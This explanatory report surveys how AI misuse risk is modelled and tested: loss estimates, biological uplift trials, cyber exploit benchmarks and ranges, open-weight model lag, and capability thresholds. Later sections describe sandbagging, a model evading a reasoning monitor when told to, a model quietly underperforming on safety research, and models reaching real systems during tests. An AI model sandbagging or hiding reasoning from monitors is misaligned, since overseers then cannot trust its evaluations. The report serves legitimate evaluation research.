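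The limit eval is the most useful idea for anyone writing a threat model. For biological or chemical weapons, it might be a trial in which an AI model guides amateurs through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. That would be slow and expensive, but it gives designers of cheaper tests a target. A model that fails at something the full trial requires would probably fail the trial too. If a model passes the full trial, no practical test is left that could rule out the danger, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as if the model may have the capability.

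Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, two cover cyberattacks, one covers AI research and one covers persuasion. The persuasion tripwire is a large rise in effect per dollar, measured for example in votes changed. Testers could measure this by comparing AI conversations with television advertising or canvassing. But Karnofsky concedes that the damage from a manipulated election is hard to quantify, and that the case for very high damage from cyberattacks is weaker than for some other risks. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, one of the worst on record, cost an estimated $10 billion.

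The list rests on informal damage estimates, and Karnofsky calls it a sketch. He is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. The timing of the cyber tripwires, at least, has held up well. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, a level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks.

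### A worked example

Damage bars like Karnofsky's require an estimate of loss. For a common crime, the simplest estimate multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

As an illustration, suppose that 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year to extort small companies, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The groups make 2,000 attempts and succeed 100 times, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. Now suppose that AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 8%. The groups then make 4,000 attempts and succeed 320 times, so the expected loss rises to $320 million a year.

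| Case | Groups | Attempts per group | Success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 10 | 5% | $1 million | $100 million |
| AI raises attempts only | 200 | 20 | 5% | $1 million | $200 million |
| AI raises success only | 200 | 10 | 8% | $1 million | $160 million |
| AI raises both | 200 | 20 | 8% | $1 million | $320 million |
| Both, and defenders also use AI | 200 | 20 | 3% | $1 million | $120 million |
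| Both, and AI attracts new groups | 400 | 20 | 8% | $1 million | $640 million |

Each change would show up in different evidence. Testers could first see a fall in the time and cost of running an attack with an AI agent, and security companies could later see more attempts per group in the intrusions they block. If breaking into networks is the bottleneck, a higher chance of success would appear first in tests of breaking into realistic networks. It would later appear as a larger share of detected intrusions ending in a loss. New groups would appear in police and industry investigations, and a change in loss per successful attack would appear in insurance claims.

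The $320 million total is very uncertain. If any one input is wrong by a factor of two, the total could be $160 million or $640 million. If all four are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, it could be $20 million or $5.12 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel out. In that case, if each input is typically off by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the total is typically off by a factor of four, which gives a range from $80 million to $1.28 billion. The estimate without AI falls inside that range.

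The ratio of the two totals is more reliable than either total alone. If the number of groups and the loss per success are the same with and without AI, any error in them cancels out of the ratio. The 3.2-fold increase then depends only on the doubling of attempts and the rise from 5% to 8%, so those inputs most deserve further testing.

The formula also treats the factors as independent, although they affect one another. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more groups. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this link out of their method to keep the calculation manageable.

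### How experts supply the numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors in nine threat models, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its figures for a world without AI are based on past incidents and on police and industry data. The researchers lacked such direct evidence for the effect of AI, so they asked experts.

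The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one threat model, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, the researchers named a benchmark task and asked what the factor's value would be if that were the hardest task the criminals' AI could do. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

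A simulation then combined the answers. It repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The resulting spread of possible losses preserves the disagreement between experts.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

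Because the process takes long, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist reviewed its estimates. They could compare the simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

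The study's best-known result, that AI available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine models, therefore depends heavily on simulated experts. The risk appeared to fall in the other two, perhaps partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the human-reviewed starting figures. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Murray and colleagues report one direct check on a human reviewer in their methodology paper. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities the reviewer had to assess, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person on one task.

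Anterola and colleagues took a faster approach, setting most of the inputs themselves. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of this increase came from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, against which they think defenders' own AI works best. If defenders' AI prevented three quarters of that 73%, the added harm would fall to $30.7 billion a year.

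They put little weight on these totals. They are more confident that public access would add more than $1 billion in damage a year, a reference point they borrow from American laws on catastrophic AI risk. The total is so far above $1 billion that even a large error would not change this conclusion. However, the comparison is loose because the laws refer to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up many small crimes over a year.

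### Rare attacks with extreme harm

An average is useful for measuring extortion because the crime happens often. With 100 expected successes a year, chance alone would usually move the count by about 10, so a rise to 320 would be obvious within a year if victims reported the attacks.

Suppose, again for illustration, that five groups in the world would attempt an attack that could kill a million people, that each tries once every ten years, and that 1% of attempts succeed. The chance of a successful attack in any year is 5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.5%. Multiplying by a million deaths gives an average of 5,000 deaths a year, but the deaths would come a million at a time, once every 200 years on average.

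Experience can't correct this estimate quickly either. If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.5%, ten years without one would be 95% likely. If AI had raised that chance tenfold, to 5%, ten years without an attack would still be 60% likely, so seeing none would barely help anyone tell the two situations apart.

A threat model should give separate ranges for the yearly chance of an attack like this and its possible death toll. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total damage when rare events cause most of it, because their experts estimate the average of each factor and not the full range of outcomes. They recommend modelling extreme cases separately. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to biological weapons but gave no total because they judged the evidence too thin.

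A deeper problem is that analysts may not have thought of the worst event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, with the two teams taking turns. American terrorism insurers have already done something similar. They have had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner and the wind direction. The exercise makes insurers work out the consequences of such a bomb, though it can't show how likely one is.

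### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that verbal descriptions leave assumptions unstated. A company that promises to act when a model "significantly" increases a risk has not said how many attackers it has in mind or how often it expects them to succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, and that events can prove a number wrong. If a threat model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, someone should review the threat model.

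Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime are so uncertain that an extra $67.9 billion could easily go unnoticed, which weakens this last argument. Only a very large error would show up in the total, so the checks have to focus on smaller quantities, such as how often a particular type of attack succeeds.

Critics worry about false precision, and some published figures show why. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates 568.17 expected casualties a year from one model's answers about a chemical weapon. For a biological weapon, the same method gives a 1.18% chance of success, while two human experts gave 16.5%. When estimates can differ by a factor of 14, the decimals are meaningless, but a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how uncertain it is.

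Some researchers prefer broad probability ranges. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, and rates each using the terms for such ranges in British intelligence assessments. For one pathway, it rates an increase in attempts as "unlikely", an increase in success as "highly likely" and an increase in severity as a "realistic possibility". Readers can see which part of the threat is expected to change, and the terms don't imply more precision than the evidence supports.

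Others decline to give a probability. Chin maps the steps to six kinds of catastrophe, including gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict, without putting numbers on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores different pathways to catastrophe but warns that the scores provide "no calibrated mapping" to the chance that one will happen. A pathway map can still show which safeguard would block which step, but not whether a risk is large enough to justify delaying a release. A developer who makes that decision without numbers is still making an implicit guess about probability.

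The supporters are right that the assumptions should be public, though the critics are right to doubt most of the totals. A developer should publish the steps, the range for each input and the reasons for that range, so that others can change an input and see how the result changes. For frequent crimes, it can also publish a total and correct it as reports come in. For rare catastrophes, separate bands for attempts, success and severity are less misleading than an average. A release should not depend in either case on whether an estimate falls just above or below a limit such as $1 billion, because one doubtful input could move it across.

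## Testing models for biological and cyber capabilities

A threat model identifies which abilities matter, and testers then check whether an AI model has them. They can use question sets, agent tasks, expert red-teaming, or controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI. Methods later in this list are generally slower and more expensive, but they more closely resemble real misuse.

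### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a set of questions that tests what a model knows. The best-known one for biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement from a list of four to ten. Expert virologists scored about 22% with 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could look up anything but could not ask colleagues or an AI model. Anthropic reports a score of 57.4% for its Mythos Preview model of April 2026.

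A high score on a question set shows that a model has knowledge that could help someone, but not that an untrained person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or manage to follow the advice. Low scores were more useful, because a developer could argue that a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to add much risk. METR (2026) points out that this argument failed once models overtook the experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

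An agent task gives the model tools and a goal. In one of Anthropic's biology tasks, the model has to design DNA fragments that fit together into a working product and also get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Mythos Preview could do either, but could not reliably do both. Tasks like this test whether a model can carry out a plan with many steps without human help. In cybersecurity such tasks are close to the actual harm, since attacks take place on computers, but in biology they cover only the desk work.

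Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists red-team Mythos Preview by working through possible attacks with it, from the first idea to release. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts found that the model helped most with subjects they knew least about, though one cautioned that people also miss more errors in such subjects.

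Red-teaming can uncover dangers that nobody thought to put in a question set, but it has no control group, and a few experts' opinions can decide the result. Anthropic would have concluded that the model might help create novel weapons if a third of the experts, and at least three, had rated it 4. On a panel of nine, one expert changing their rating could change that conclusion. In an outside review of Anthropic's tests of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three judged the model's help with chemical weapons.

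Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. The largest biological trial so far cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR estimates that LAB-Bench, a biology question set, cost $2.9 million to create, but testers can quickly rerun a question set on each new model, while a trial needs people in a laboratory for weeks. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check how much the quicker tests can be trusted.

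### Biological uplift trials

Trials have looked at planning, computer-based problems and laboratory work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial by Anthropic, the only human uplift trial it lists across seven developers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run by the research group Active Site. In all of these trials, the control group had the internet but no AI model.

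| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, in up to two days | "Notable uplift", according to Zhang and colleagues | |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience | Make bacteria produce a harmless protein, in about three days | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
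| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Solve hard biology problems on a computer, in up to 13 hours | About 17% correct | About 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Carry out the main laboratory steps for making a virus, in eight weeks | 4 of 77 completed them | 5 of 76 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 18 biologists with PhDs | Write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, in 16 hours | 4.3 critical errors on average | Significantly worse protocols |

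AI helped most clearly with desk work. On the virology test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them ahead of the experts. The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, and overall accuracy rose about 3.5 times.

AI helped on every test except a virus-design task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the part of the job AI does best, finding the right source. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

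Anthropic's 2026 trial shows how a statistically significant improvement can still fall short of a dangerous one. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the best of them made two. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. The trial also shows that results from small groups are noisy. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, and a later one using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, but the newer model was probably not worse. Each group had only ten people, and the earlier group had four days in which to use its 16 hours, while the later group had three.

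The Los Alamos pilot had only five people in each group. If AI had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as favourable to AI about one time in four. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four successes out of five with AI and three out of five without, though the paper's account of the control group's attempts includes only two successes. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't measure what novices could do alone. The paper presents the pilot mainly as a lesson in how to run such studies, and recommends splitting the procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can see where AI helps.

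### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could carry out the work in a real laboratory. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques. They worked through 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. They received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

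About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few participants in either group finished. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

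Other results from the trial favour AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. The researchers also divided the four tasks that followed basic pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks after seeing the data, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025, which are now more than a year old, gave a modest benefit that might be zero.

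The result surprised many specialists. Experts and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

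### Why good answers may not produce a working experiment

Specialists write the questions in benchmarks like the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical language that already points to the relevant details, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. The DNA-assembly task supports this, as the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and the AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

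Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. An early version of the study, run at Los Alamos, used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none.

Errors also add up over a long procedure because a novice has to complete every step. Question sets don't measure this effect because each answer is scored separately.

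The gap between a model's answers and its users' results may be smaller for skilled people, who can reject bad advice and carry out good advice. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), changes that GPT-5 proposed made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. The result covers only one procedure and doesn't compare groups, but it shows that a model's suggestions can work in a real laboratory. No large trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists at the bench. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

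Laboratory trials can also overstate or understate the risk. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that its participants did not. But the participants could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A determined person with months to practise might get more out of the same models. The trial also cast doubt on the idea that the need for unwritten skill protects society, because more than half the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI.

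### Exploit benchmarks and simulated networks

A cyber test can come closer to the real harm than a biology test, because the model can attack a copy of real software. In an exploit-development benchmark, for example, testers give the model a known software flaw and ask it to build an exploit, which is a working attack on that flaw.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns partial credit as it advances through 16 graded capabilities, according to TechInformed. It has to reach the faulty code, crash the program, read and change memory, take over the program's flow, and run any code it chooses. The last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker hijack the target.

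Partial credit lets testers see a model getting closer to a working exploit before it can build one. But the benchmark supplies the flaw, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find unknown flaws, which a zero-day exploit requires. Testers need separate tasks to measure that ability.

Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can combine many skills in one attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a range the institute uses called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

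The cyber range is easier than a real network in several ways. It has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. Its builders have also made sure that a route to the end exists. The test starts after the attacker has gained a foothold, so it leaves out the most important step for any gang whose main difficulty is getting in. When a model stalls, testers can't always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. More realistic test environments are also risky, since some models have reached real organisations' systems during cyber tests.

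### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran both kinds of test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, so defenders had at most a few days to act on it before anyone could download the model.

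Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026, scored 24.4%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

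For a small company, the most important result is one the averages don't show: Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The best closed models are much more reliable, finishing in six or seven attempts out of ten, but a criminal who can try many companies at low cost doesn't need a reliable model.

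The results are imprecise because there were few attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample, scoring zero on them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The institutes ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

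The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and understate how much more help an ordinary criminal could get from Kimi K3 than from the public versions of the American models, which have safeguards.

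### Open-weight models and the warning that defenders get

The two institutes track open-weight models separately because the usual remedies stop working once people have downloaded the weights. A developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. These measures don't affect a copy on a private computer, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some open-weight models hardly refuse even before anyone modifies them. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

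UK AISI estimates that a full run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

The best closed models have so far been ahead of open-weight models in cyber ability, which gives defenders a warning period. When a closed model shows a new ability, defenders can expect an open-weight model to match it some months later, without the same safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model in Epoch's cyber index, scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

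Anthropic published its tests of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model with similar cyber ability would arrive in March or April 2027. A hospital that read the test results that day would have about half a year to fix its remote-access servers, separate its networks and test its backups. Many organisations need that long to approve a budget. Developers can give more warning by announcing what a model can do before they release it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

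The open-weight lag is an average, and estimates of it differ. In July 2026 UK AISI put it at four months on short tasks and nearly seven on its cyber range, down from between six and ten months through most of 2025. It cautions that these figures may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A prudent defender would plan for a lag of four months.

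There may be no warning for individual software flaws. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The exploits were not zero-days, because Firefox's developers already knew of the flaws. To close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, defenders have to ship fixes faster or hide them until the update is ready.

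### How tests mislead

A low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI scored 25.3% on a molecular biology test, while the best model scored 49.2% alone. The novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. Professional testers can also underestimate a model if they ask only once, stop it too early, or count a refusal as a lack of skill.

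Evaluators have several ways to check for weak elicitation. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. UK AISI gives a model five attempts at each short task, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. They also repeated their comparison of open-weight and closed models with 20 times as many tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. In the virology trial, Anthropic compared its biologists with Mythos Preview working as an agent with extra tools. The agent averaged 4.0 critical errors and the biologists averaged 4.3, so the biologists were probably not limiting the model's performance much.

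These checks can reveal poor elicitation but can't prove that nobody could do better. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its methods to them. If so, the true lag is a little shorter than its estimate, and defenders have less time.

A benchmark is saturated when models have nearly maxed it out, as they have with Cybench. Anthropic dropped the chemical and biological tests that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of running influence campaigns in which a version of the model without safeguards scored high enough to reach one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Although the simulated targets are a good reason for doubt, saturation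 is a poor one, because a model that passes nearly everything has at least the ability that the test measures. After an inconclusive result, the developer should run a harder test and assume the higher level until then.

Scores on a new, harder test can't be compared with scores on an old one, so UK AISI keeps 70 of its 96 short tasks as a fixed set for comparing models over time.

Leaked answers inflate scores. A model may have seen the questions in its training data, or a model or person may find them online during the test. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. People using AI also beat the models working alone most clearly on that test, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. The researchers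 attribute this difference to the back-and-forth between person and model, but leaked answers could explain part of it.

The best protection against test material leaking into training data is to use material that nobody has published. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave Anthropic an RNA-design task with unpublished sequences that it had already given to 57 human specialists. Mythos Preview scored in the top quarter of them, which a leak cannot explain. Recent material also helps, but only for a while. ExploitBench uses flaws from after 2023, but Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026 and may include descriptions of some of them. Evaluators can check for this effect by comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks of similar difficulty.

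The testing failures that are hardest to detect come from the model's own behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in use, or it may deliberately do worse, which is called sandbagging. Better prompts and bigger budgets don't solve this, because the model can already do the task but isn't showing it.

Evaluators can check for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, studying its internal activity, and comparing its test results with its performance in ordinary work. A model may be sandbagging if it does well at harmless biology but badly at dangerous biology of the same difficulty, provided that it isn't refusing. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and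 at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, so this finding is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model. In November 2026, OpenAI reported an actual case of underperformance, in which one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

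## Deciding that a capability threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold describes what someone could do with a model in the real world. Tests measure only parts of that, so somebody has to weigh the results and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### From test scores to a decision

For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

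The standard of proof is "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no single score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether the model had reached the High threshold in biology. A model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

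| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI relied on the last column, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Astra passed three of the four tests by that measure, but only two on its raw scores. OpenAI also suspected that two of the three tests Astra passed were saturated. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and said that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion.

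The Critical level in biology includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra passed none of the four tests for it. In one test, the model had to predict how readily bat coronaviruses would enter cells through the receptor proteins of various mammals. Its best score was 0.45, against an indicative threshold of 0.75. OpenAI based three of the four thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and describes them as preliminary, so its judgement that Astra is below Critical depends heavily on expert opinion.

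### The High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's general rule is that a High capability significantly increases an existing risk, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The table shows how OpenAI applies the rule to cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
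| Critical | It develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A hardened system is one whose owners have fixed the usual weak points and added extra defences. An extortion gang with a High model could run many more of the attacks gangs already run. With a Critical model, it could also use zero-day exploits to break into well-defended companies.

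When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not specified safeguards for the Critical level. Its models were well below that level, and it expected to update the framework before any of them reached Critical.

### Why developers act when they "cannot rule out" a capability

A model's failure on a test can't prove that it lacks an ability, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that waited for proof that a model had crossed a threshold would tend to act too late. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer adds safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold.

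Low scores are even less reassuring if a model could be hiding its ability. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance if Astra attempted it.

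The standard also makes sense because the two mistakes have very different consequences. In a false alarm, the developer restricts a model that is not dangerous. Research stops or slows, customers wait, and security teams do without a tool that could have found flaws in their own software. After release, the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might pause long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

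If a developer misses a crossed threshold, it treats a dangerous model as an ordinary one. Thieves could steal weights that lacked enough protection, the model could attack outside systems from a poorly sealed test environment, or a public release could give criminals new exploits before anyone had written fixes. This mistake can be harder to undo than an unnecessary pause, since the developer can resume work within days but cannot recover stolen weights.

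Suppose a miss would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected harm from the two mistakes is equal when the chance that the model has the capability is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Above that, the developer should add the safeguards, provided they work. If a miss were only five times as bad, the developer should add them above about 17%.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost every model, because nobody can rule anything out completely. The standard needs a stated margin, and OpenAI does not give one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests a safety buffer: estimate how much a score could rise with better testing, and add that amount before comparing the score with the threshold. Counting refusals as successes is a limited version of this, because it does not account for better prompts or tools.

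### Astra: from suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated its previous models no higher than High. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The company paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Monitors began reading Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests, and could alert staff to interrupt it.

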